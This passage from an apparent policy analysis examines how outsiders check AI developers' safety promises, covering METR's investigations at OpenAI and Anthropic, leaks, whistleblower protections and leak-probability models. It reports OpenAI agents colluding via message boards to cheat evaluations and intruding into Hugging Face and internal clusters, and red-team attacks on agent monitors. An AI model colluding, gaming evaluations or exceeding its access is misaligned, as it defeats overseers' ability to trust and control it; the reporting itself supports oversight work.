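Leaks had covered some of the same material. Reuters's sources described the agent's notes, but Reuters could not link those notes to the attack. METR could trace individual messages to the agents that wrote and read them. OpenAI had already described the message boards at a security conference, but SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* credits METR and Redwood with new details about how the agents communicated.

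METR could also ask for better data and estimate what was still missing, which a reporter with a leaked file can rarely do. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted gaps, OpenAI provided an overlapping set of 1,196 from agents that had used the message board. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

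METR could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers had no access either. The Decoder reports that METR considers a thorough investigation to require, among other things, being able to run every model in an incident and searching the training data for similar behaviour. METR also had far too much material to read in six days, so it delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose own agents had used the message board. METR acknowledges that it did not notice some of the model's mistakes for some time.

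The agreed scope was a bigger limitation for judging OpenAI's commitments. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded the agents' use of message boards during training since May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. None of the seven questions covered whether OpenAI should have rated its research prototype Critical. METR therefore described a failure in internal use in great detail but provided little evidence on whether OpenAI had followed its own framework.

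### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

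Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

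The interval understates the uncertainty in the result because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that different assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that METR found most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate was 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper.

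METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. If the poll result had leaked alone, people could easily have mistaken it for a measure of how much faster Anthropic's research had become.

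An earlier estimate shows what METR gained from inside access. In July, METR (2026) tried to estimate from outside how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers, and one version of its calculation gave 2.33 to 2.66 times. But AI might write longer code than people do for the same purpose, or code barely worth having, and METR noted that internal data could help resolve this. The autumn assessment measured model progress instead, so the figures are not directly comparable. For that assessment, METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models and could place them on a timeline by the date when most employees got access.

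Readers can follow only part of this reasoning. According to the redaction summary in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

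Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder and now its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a good reason to withhold a new research method, but outsiders cannot judge how many of the redactions it justifies.

The accounts of powerful internal models that Axios gathered in November are consistent with rapid progress, but they do not show how much faster Anthropic was moving than before.

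### The public and private risk reports

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered events up to 15 July. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported.

According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

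Since 1.97 is less than two, the public wording could be literally true and still give readers the wrong impression. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Chan and Huamani quote its conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

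This comparison bears more directly on a commitment than anything in the Hugging Face investigation. Anyone can check whether Anthropic has published a risk report on time, but checking whether the public version is a fair summary requires access to the private evidence. Anthropic has promised to share unredacted risk reports with regular-clearance staff, so many employees may have been able to make the same comparison. They would have needed permission to publish it, which METR had.

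METR did not show that Anthropic had broken its policy. Whether Anthropic broke it depends on what the policy required the public report to include and what Anthropic had to do once a model crossed the early-warning threshold.

A company may also revise a risk report around the time of an outside review. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and said it expected Anthropic to update the public version with changes the review anticipated. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report too. It had not done so when Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to request one next time.

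### Reports that only regulators receive

Governments receive some information about internal use that the public does not. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the state's public records law does not give outsiders a right to see it.

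The developer writes these summaries, so officials may face the same problem as readers of Anthropic's public risk report. Every sentence in a summary can be accurate while the summary still omits the most important doubt. The office would need the underlying assessment, or an evaluator who had read it, to detect the omission.

The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to send the AI Office a fuller report on each covered model before putting the model on the market. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report includes how signatories use the model to develop or evaluate other models. The public receives a summary at most. Because the deadline depends on a market release, the report may come late, or never, for a model that a company uses only internally.

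Confidential reports could still make a later leak more useful. If an internal risk assessment leaked, a regulator could compare it with what the developer had reported, though journalists and other outsiders could not.

### Authorised access compared with leaks

| | METR at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic, acceleration study | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven agreed questions | Whether progress had sped up, and how much AI contributed | Whatever the source saw or the file contains |
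| Timing | Report about six weeks after the attack | Report a week after the study ended | Days to several years after the event |
| Independence | No payment, but access by invitation | No payment, but access by invitation | No permission needed, but sources may have their own motives |
| Developer's power to withhold | Could redact any non-public information | Could redact any non-public information | Cannot edit the leak, but can deter sources |

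METR published much faster than most leaks about internal approvals emerged. But it came to OpenAI by agreement with the company, and only after the Hugging Face incident was known. An invited evaluator cannot investigate an incident that the developer has hidden from everyone outside the company.

Evaluators can, however, discover flaws that no employee knows about and so none can leak. METR's *Updates* list two exercises in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside a company. The first was at Anthropic in March and the second, with Redwood, at OpenAI in October. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. By contrast, employees can notice and report disconnected monitoring, as one of Reuters' sources did.

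The evaluators could also have helped with questions that leaks left open, if the companies had agreed to a wider scope. At Anthropic, METR reviewed data on computing power and headcount to explain the pace of progress. Similar records at OpenAI could show whether it is meeting its pledge of a fifth of its computing power. METR's 2026 publications do not review that pledge, exit agreements or commercial contracts.

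### Dependence on the companies' goodwill

METR is funded by donations, so its income does not depend on the developers' approval in the way a paid auditor's might. In the six months to August, it raised about $71 million in commitments. It does accept free use of the companies' models, including about $400,000 worth for the Hugging Face investigation. The greater danger to its independence is that a company could decline to invite it back.

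METR acknowledges that this affects its work. In its pilot early in 2026, it let companies leave silently, partly to maintain good relations. It challenged relatively few redactions and sometimes omitted unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although these would help outsiders judge which developer was keeping its promises best.

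During its investigation at OpenAI, METR worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators after an incident. This concern influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stands by its conclusions. OpenAI limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report. METR paraphrased some of the omitted excerpts and stated that no redaction was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

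METR appears willing to publish unwelcome findings, since it criticised Anthropic's risk report in the month that the company planned to sell shares to the public. But readers cannot know which criticisms METR softened or left out. Employees may also hesitate to speak freely to evaluators after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that one of them linked to communications with METR.

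### Weight security remains largely unexamined

None of the reviews METR lists for 2026 is specifically about whether someone could steal a developer's model weights. The Hugging Face investigation came close to the subject, since OpenAI had said that by 19 July its agents had gained administrator permissions on one of its computing clusters. But the investigation did not cover the extent of that breach, so METR could not establish whether the agents had come close to the weights.

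Outside assessors face a real risk of attack. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

METR (2026) restricts its most sensitive information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames. A review of weight security could go further by keeping all the evidence on the developer's premises and equipment, so that evaluators would take away only their verdict.

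## Why some commitments leak more than others

Whether a broken promise leaks depends partly on how many people see the evidence and whether publishing it could do harm. Few people read the records that show how well a developer guards its model weights, and publishing one could help a thief. OpenAI routinely gave its exit papers to departing staff, and publishing them put nobody in danger. But these papers stayed secret for about five years, while the people who held them had money to lose by talking.

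### Seven records compared

The table compares seven kinds of record on five points and lists what has leaked. Developers rarely reveal how many people can open a document, so the entries on readers are rough estimates.

| Record | Readers | Does one document show the breach? | Can a lay reader grasp it? | Does an outsider hold a copy? | Harm from disclosure | What leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
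| OpenAI's exit papers | Departing staff, managers, lawyers | Yes, for the terms themselves | Yes | Yes, former staff | Little | Documents |
| Meta's chatbot standards | Many staff and contractors | Yes, beside Meta's stated policy | Yes | Probably, contractors | Little | Documents |
| OpenAI's contract with Microsoft | Executives, lawyers, some investors | Partly: it shows a power but not its use | With explanation | Yes, Microsoft | Mainly commercial | Accounts of terms |
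| OpenAI's computing budgets | Senior managers; each team knows its own share | No | The complaint, but not the figures | None known | Mainly commercial | Accounts |
| Weight security records | Security staff, some leaders | Rarely | In outline | Perhaps an auditor | High | Accounts |
| Safety test results | Testers, reviewers, sometimes most staff | Only with the method and the limit | Seldom | Sometimes, outside testers | High for weapons and hacking | Accounts and a draft announcement |
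| Release approvals | Reviewers, executives, directors | Sometimes | Usually | Rarely | Usually little | Accounts and some messages |

A working manual like Meta's is hard to keep secret because anyone who reads it could leak it. But a document with many readers does not always leak. Many Anthropic staff may have been able to read the private version of the company's August risk report, yet the public learned through METR how it differed from the published one.

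A leaker could expose OpenAI's exit terms with one set of documents. Proving that OpenAI had broken its computing pledge would require several sets of figures, which may be stored in separate files with separate permissions. Each file the leaker opens gives the company another chance to notice.

Reporters also need a story that their readers can follow. Anyone can see what is wrong with a rule that lets a chatbot flirt with a child, but a test score means little without its scale and threshold. This is a problem even when the information is public. xAI published both its limit on lying and the score that exceeded it, and it took a specialist to compare the two.

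A developer has much less control over records that others hold. Former employees had OpenAI's exit papers at home, and Microsoft had its own copy of the contract. Hugging Face could announce the July break-in without waiting for OpenAI because it had its own evidence.

The potential harm from a disclosure deters conscientious people most. In his Senate testimony, William Saunders warned the public about weaknesses in OpenAI's access controls without explaining how to exploit them. An employee worried about a model's biological weapons capabilities has the same reason to describe the concern but keep the test files private. On the most dangerous subjects, the people most troubled by a broken commitment may therefore be the least willing to publish proof of it.

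### The chance that someone talks

A simple formula shows how much the number of readers could matter. Suppose *n* people know a secret and each has probability *p* of leaking it in any one year. Each person stays silent for the year with probability 1 − *p*. If they all decide independently, the chance that everyone stays silent for *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*), so the chance of at least one leak is:

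1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

Suppose each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year (an invented value for *p*). With 2,000 readers, the chance of a leak within one year is about 86%. With 30 readers, it is about 3%, rising to 14% over five years. For a leak to be as likely with 30 readers as with 2,000, each of the 30 would have to be about 65 times as likely to talk.

The formula gives the chance that somebody leaks, which is higher than the chance that outsiders get proof. Suppose the proof consists of three files, and a different group of 30 people can open each one. Someone in each group would have to leak. At the same rate, the chance of that happening within a year is about 1 in 39,000. Dividing up information this way, called compartmentalisation, protects a secret far better than reducing the number of readers.

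### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to argue that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon be exposed. He estimated *p* from three real secrets that insiders had revealed. The last column below shows what the simple formula gives for 2,000 readers using his estimates.

| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year | Chance of a leak within a year, 2,000 readers |
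|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% | 0.8% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% | 0.8% |
| Faulty forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.025% | 39% |

All three estimates are well below 0.1%, so the figure of 86% should not be read as a forecast for an AI company. Grimes meant his estimates to be low. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. He also counted far more people than could have known, which lowers the estimated chance that any one of them would leak. The 30,000 in the first row, for example, are the agency's entire staff.

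Grimes's formula also differs from the simple one in that it understates the risk for large groups. He wrote the chance of exposure as 1 − e^(−*tφ*), where *φ* is the expected number of leaks a year, and set *φ* equal to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* for *N* people. But that expression is the chance of at least one leak in a year, which can never exceed one, whereas 2,000 people who each have a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year would produce two leaks a year on average. The two formulas nearly agree for 30 readers at 0.1%, but for 2,000 readers his gives 58% instead of 86%.

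In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader of the journal, nmrqip (2016), pointed out a different mistake. When the number of people changed over time, the equations implied that the chance of a secret having come out could fall as the years passed, which is impossible. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed the equations. His main conclusions stood because they assumed groups of constant size.

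The philosopher Kurtis Hagen raises more basic objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He points out that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that did not. Likewise, an estimate of *p* based on the leaks from OpenAI and Meta would leave out every secret that their staff have kept.

Hagen also objects to counting whole institutions. For the moon landing, Grimes used NASA's peak workforce of 411,000, but Hagen thinks perhaps only a few hundred people could have revealed a hoax. An AI developer with thousands of employees may likewise have only a few dozen who know that a safety review did not take place. A leak also does not always expose a secret, because people may not believe it. Hagen gives the example of deathbed confessions about the Kennedy assassination, which few experts accept.

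### People do not leak independently

The most serious problem with both formulas is that they assume each person decides independently whether to talk. Grimes acknowledged that his model ignored how people influence one another, which they clearly do at AI companies. OpenAI's exit terms gave everyone who received them the same reason to stay silent at the same time. After Kelsey Piper published her first report, the documents themselves came out within a week.

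Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody leaks, and in the tenth a crisis gives every reader a 1% chance of doing so. Each reader's average chance is still 0.1% a year. At least one of 2,000 readers is almost certain to leak in a crisis, but because crises come only one year in ten, the chance of a leak in any given year is 10%, rather than the 86% it would be if readers leaked independently. For 30 readers the chance is 2.6%, hardly different from before. The larger group is therefore only about four times as likely to leak as the smaller one, compared with 29 times under independence.

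This fits the history of the exit papers better than leaks at a steady rate would. It also means a developer can share documents widely for years without a leak and then have several leak in a month. The number of readers still matters, but what makes people willing to talk may matter more.

### Why people come forward

Much of the evidence on motives comes from other industries. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. For each case, they used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields, including what the person had seen, whom they told and what happened to them. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They give a range where information was missing.

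At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, and at least a third also seemed to hold a grudge. Money played a part in 27% of cases, although few of these people could have claimed an official reward. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. This suggests that many leaks begin as complaints that managers failed to resolve. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power may be an example.

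Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of whistleblowers, and 43–57% suffered damage to their careers. At least 43% had feared retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their reports.

These figures cover only people who blew the whistle, and only famous cases, so they don't measure how many others saw similar wrongdoing and kept quiet. Beri and Baker acknowledge both limits and think the fame of the cases helps explain why only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity. Most of the AI insiders who spoke to Fortune, the Washington Post and Axios did so anonymously.

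### Rivals and losing factions

Some of the most detailed evidence about OpenAI comes from people who had fallen out with its leadership. Ilya Sutskever compiled his memos while preparing to vote Sam Altman out. Dario Amodei, whose notes describe Microsoft's reported veto over mergers, now runs a competitor.

A power struggle can bring together material that compartmentalisation normally keeps apart, as it did in Sutskever's memos. Few employees worried about a single safety review would have had the access, time or allies to assemble that material. The dispute created a record that reporters could use more than two years later.

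The same purpose makes the record one-sided. People building a case against a chief executive have little reason to include the reviews that went well. Readers can allow for this by separating the original material from the commentary. Jason Kwon's message about GPT-4 Turbo means the same thing no matter who passed it to a reporter, although an omitted reply could change how it looks. The source matters much more for Amodei's judgment of how badly the merger provision damaged OpenAI's charter.

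Factional leakers also favour material that helps them in a fight over who should run the company. A claim that the chief executive misled the board is much more useful for this than a list of employees with access to model weights, even if the list would show a more dangerous breach. Such leaks have therefore revealed a lot about trust among OpenAI's leaders and very little about the security of its models.

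### The dismissals of 2024

In April 2024 The Information reported, citing one unnamed person, that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was not clear what either was supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on safety and was an ally of Sutskever. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team.

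Aschenbrenner later said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI considered the document sensitive, but he disagreed.

Aschenbrenner also linked his dismissal to his memo warning the board about weak security. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that he received a formal HR warning after raising the subject, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was a reason for firing him. OpenAI told the New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure. Neither the document nor the HR warning is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule or using one against a critic.

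### The dismissals of October 2026

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had worked closely on its safety commitments. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. When the news broke on 1 October, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

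A week later the three published a four-page letter. They denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, which The Information had reported on 1 September, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives their individual accounts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job".

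Wang said she was told she had been fired for accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it, but it had not. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

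OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," it said in a statement quoted by BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI did not publish its evidence. An employer may have good reasons to keep a personnel investigation private, but outsiders are left to weigh three fairly specific accounts against a general accusation.

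One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict METR's work, has not come true so far. In November, the company announced an agreement with METR and three other assessors. The agreement is some evidence that OpenAI did not want to exclude outside evaluators, but it does not show whether employees now feel able to talk to them freely.

### What dismissals deter

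A dismissal can discourage leaks whether or not it was fair. These cases leave employees unsure what they are allowed to share. If sending a planning document to three researchers for comment can count as a leak, and an employee whose job includes talking to METR can lose that job over how he did it, cautious employees may stop having conversations that the company would have allowed.

In the simple formula, deterrence lowers *p*. Halving *p* from 0.1% to 0.05% cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 86% to 63% for a secret with 2,000 readers, and from 3% to 1.5% for one with 30. A fairly mild deterrent can therefore halve the risk for a secret that few people know, but a widely shared one would still be likely to leak.

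The October dismissals did not stop leaks. Axios's November article on staff doubts about unreleased models relied on interviews with more than two dozen people. Opening or copying a file can leave a trace on a company's systems that a phone call from home usually does not. Fear of dismissal may therefore change how people leak more than how often, leading to fewer documents and more unnamed accounts. That would make it even harder to prove the breaches that need detailed records as evidence.

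Tighter internal access also makes leaks less likely, and safety commitments sometimes require it. The White House commitment to restrict access to unreleased weights also limits how many people could witness a security failure. Wang's account, if accurate, shows that companies do not always remove permissions when people stop needing them. Removing them promptly would improve security but also leave fewer people able to discover a breach by chance.

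### What whistleblower laws protect

In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection from retaliation. They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. A hotline helps when managers don't know about a problem, but it is much less useful when the complaint is about a decision they made.

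A year later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended clear legal protection for whistleblowers to help reveal information that developers don't choose to publish. California's SB 53 now gives some protection to employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel.

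SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so it should protect an evaluator who reports that the company skipped a promised test. The law is most useful for commitments on testing, weight security and internal use, where leaked documents are rare. It does much less for someone who reveals an unfair exit agreement or a permissive chatbot rule. California's general labour law protects a wider range of employees who report suspected legal violations to the authorities, but breaking a voluntary promise is not always illegal.

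California's SB 53 does not protect employees who take their evidence to a journalist. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act applies to reports of infringements, can protect people who go public in certain circumstances, for example when they have already reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action. In California, a successful report may lead to an investigation or a fine without the public seeing the evidence.

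Legal protection also leaves employees with much of the financial cost of speaking out. Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, and suggest that the share may need to be higher for AI than the SEC's 10–30%. SB 53 offers no such reward. Even if it did, 30% of its maximum penalty would be $300,000, less than the roughly $2 million of equity Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

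## What leaks and their absence prove about compliance

The absence of a leak is good evidence that a developer kept its promise if a breach would probably have leaked, but very weak evidence otherwise. An outsider can calculate how large this difference is from two probabilities, the prior and the detection probability *d*. The prior is the chance of a breach that the outsider assumes before considering leaks, and *d* is the chance that a breach would have leaked by now.

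### How far silence lowers the chance of a breach

Suppose 1,000 developers make the same promise and 300 break it, so the prior probability of a breach is 30%. Under the simple leak model, *d*, the probability that a breach leaks, is 0.86 for a secret with 2,000 readers. So 258 breaches leak and 42 stay hidden. The 700 developers that kept the promise have no breach to leak, which makes 742 developers without a leak. Of those, 42 broke the promise, or about 6%.

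With only 30 readers, *d* is 0.03. Nine breaches leak and 291 stay hidden, so 291 of the 991 silent developers broke the promise, or about 29%. In general:

chance of a breach given silence = prior × (1 − *d*) ÷ [prior × (1 − *d*) + (1 − prior)]

The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either of them for an AI developer. The table shows the results for other values.

| *d* | Prior of 10% | Prior of 30% | Prior of 60% |
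|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2% | 6% | 17% |
| 0.33 | 7% | 22% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 10% | 29% | 59% |

Silence multiplies the odds of a breach by 1 − *d*, whatever the prior. When *d* is 0.03, the odds fall by only 3%, so the lack of leaks should barely change how much anyone trusts the developer. Silence never raises the odds, so an outsider who treats it as a sign of a cover-up needs separate evidence of one.

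A *d* as high as 0.86 is much less certain for any real promise. Grimes's highest leak rate, from the FBI's faulty forensic science, gives a *d* of 0.39 for 2,000 readers, and silence then lowers a 30% prior only to 21%. If people leak mostly during crises, and a crisis comes one year in ten as in the earlier example, *d* is 0.10 and the estimate falls only to 28%. A year without leaks may therefore prove little, even about a document that thousands of people can open.

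Outsiders may also learn later that silence was weaker evidence of compliance than they thought. Suppose someone had put *d* at 0.86 for OpenAI's promises, then lowered it to 0.10 when the exit papers came out. Their estimate of the chance that OpenAI broke any other given promise from those years should go back up from 6% to 28%, even though nobody had discovered a second breach.

### How many breaches can stay hidden

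A developer that makes many promises could have broken several without a leak. If each breach has the same chance *d* of leaking, independently of the others, the chance that *k* breaches all stay hidden is (1 − *d*)^*k*. By a common convention, an outcome with less than a 5% chance counts as implausible.

When *d* is 0.86, one breach has a 14% chance of staying hidden and two have a 2% chance, so if nothing has leaked, more than one breach is implausible. When *d* is 0.03, 98 breaches have just over a 5% chance of all staying hidden. One and 98 are upper limits, not estimates, because a developer with no breaches would have no leaks either. But few developers have made 98 separate promises about weight security, so if *d* is 0.03, a developer could have broken all of its promises and it would not be surprising that nothing had leaked.

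Breaches don't leak independently, because one unhappy employee may reveal several together. This makes silence even weaker evidence of compliance. If nobody is willing to leak in nine years out of ten, the chance of a year without leaks is at least 90% however many promises the developer broke, so a quiet year can't rule out any number of breaches.

### When a leak may be wrong

The calculation so far assumes that nobody reports a breach that did not happen. That assumption is reasonable for an authenticated document, but a witness can misunderstand what they saw. Suppose witnesses wrongly accuse 1% of the developers that kept their promise. When *d* is 0.03, the public hears nine true accounts and seven false ones, so an uncorroborated account has a 56% chance of being right. That chance rises to 97% when *d* is 0.86.

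An unconfirmed report about a well-kept secret therefore deserves more caution than a similar report about a widely shared document, unless mistaken reports about secrets are also rarer. They may well be, since fewer people are in a position to make them.

### How finance researchers estimated undetected fraud

Finance researchers faced the same problem with corporate fraud, because they could count only the frauds that came out. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) got around it by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen. Andersen was one of the five biggest American accounting firms and audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. About a fifth of large listed US companies used Andersen that year and had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for old problems, as did journalists and investors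 betting on a fall in share prices.

The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, looking for frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups before the collapse, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients. The normal detection rate is then the share of other companies at which fraud surfaced, divided by the share of former Andersen clients at which it did.

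Auditors exposed 21 of these frauds. The published figures imply that seven were at former Andersen clients and 14 at other companies, or 2.0% of the first group and 0.6% of the second. Dividing the second percentage by the first gives a detection rate of 0.29. With so few cases, a single one can change the rate noticeably. If there had been six at former Andersen clients instead of seven, it would have been 0.34.

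For other measures of misconduct, the estimated share that normally comes to light was 0.34 for corrections to published accounts (excluding clerical errors), 0.52 for enforcement actions by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and 0.47 for securities fraud in general. The researchers' best estimate, which pools the auditors' cases with the corrected accounts, is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), or only about a third of frauds. The researchers use "fraud" loosely, since the companies settled the alleged cases and nobody proved intent.

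The evidence supports the first assumption fairly well. Andersen's clients had looked no more fraudulent than other companies in 1998–2000. In 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The second assumption is unlikely to be completely true, which makes the 33% estimate of the normal detection rate an upper limit. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds at former Andersen clients, for example, the normal rate would be 27%.

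The estimate has also changed between versions of the study. A 2014 draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, put the rate at a quarter.

A detection rate can be used to estimate how common misconduct is. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that figure by the detection rate of 0.33 gives a total of about 10%, close to the 10–18% that other research had suggested, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. With a detection rate for broken safety promises, an outsider could estimate the prior probability of a violation rather than guess it.

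The one-third figure for fraud should not be applied to AI developers. An earlier paper by the same researchers, Dyck, Morse and Zingales's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), found that detection depended more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on investors, auditors or the SEC. Access to information and the prospect of a financial reward made people significantly more likely to come forward. Staff who handle model weights have the access, but California's SB 53 offers them no reward. Investors who lose money to a fraud can also sue, whereas a skipped safety test may cause no losses for years. One third could easily be too high for promises about weights and tests, and too low for a chatbot manual that hundreds of contractors use.

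### Could inside access do the same job?

Andersen's collapse was useful because it was sudden, affected many companies at once, and did not single them out for being dishonest. Inside access to AI developers has so far had none of these features. OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation only after its models had broken into Hugging Face. When developers expect evaluators, they can tidy up before the evaluators arrive. METR's pilot in early 2026 covered four companies, far too few for statistics of this kind.

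The level of scrutiny also varies between reviews, even at the same company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Two weeks later, METR reviewed a different section of the same report with access to extensive additional data. If the second review had found more problems, the reason might have been the greater access rather than the different section.

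Reviews like these can find faults that leaks haven't. In its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR used non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. This doesn't show that Anthropic broke a commitment, because METR was reviewing the report's argument.

The closest parallel to the Andersen case at an AI developer came in July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to look for similar break-ins by its own models. As in the Andersen case, an event at one company increased scrutiny at another, and hidden incidents came out. However, Anthropic searched its own records and decided what to report, and the incidents did not necessarily breach a commitment.

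A better test would start with a list of specific promises at several developers. Evaluators would check randomly chosen promises at random times, without warning the developer. They would then count the breaches they found and see how many had already leaked. If they found 12 breaches of promises about weights and tests, and one had leaked, the detection rate for those promises would be about 8%. As with fraud, this would be an upper limit, because the evaluators would miss some breaches too. Developers would have to give up control of the scope, and the evaluators would need to publish at least the totals.

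### Ranking developers by their leaks

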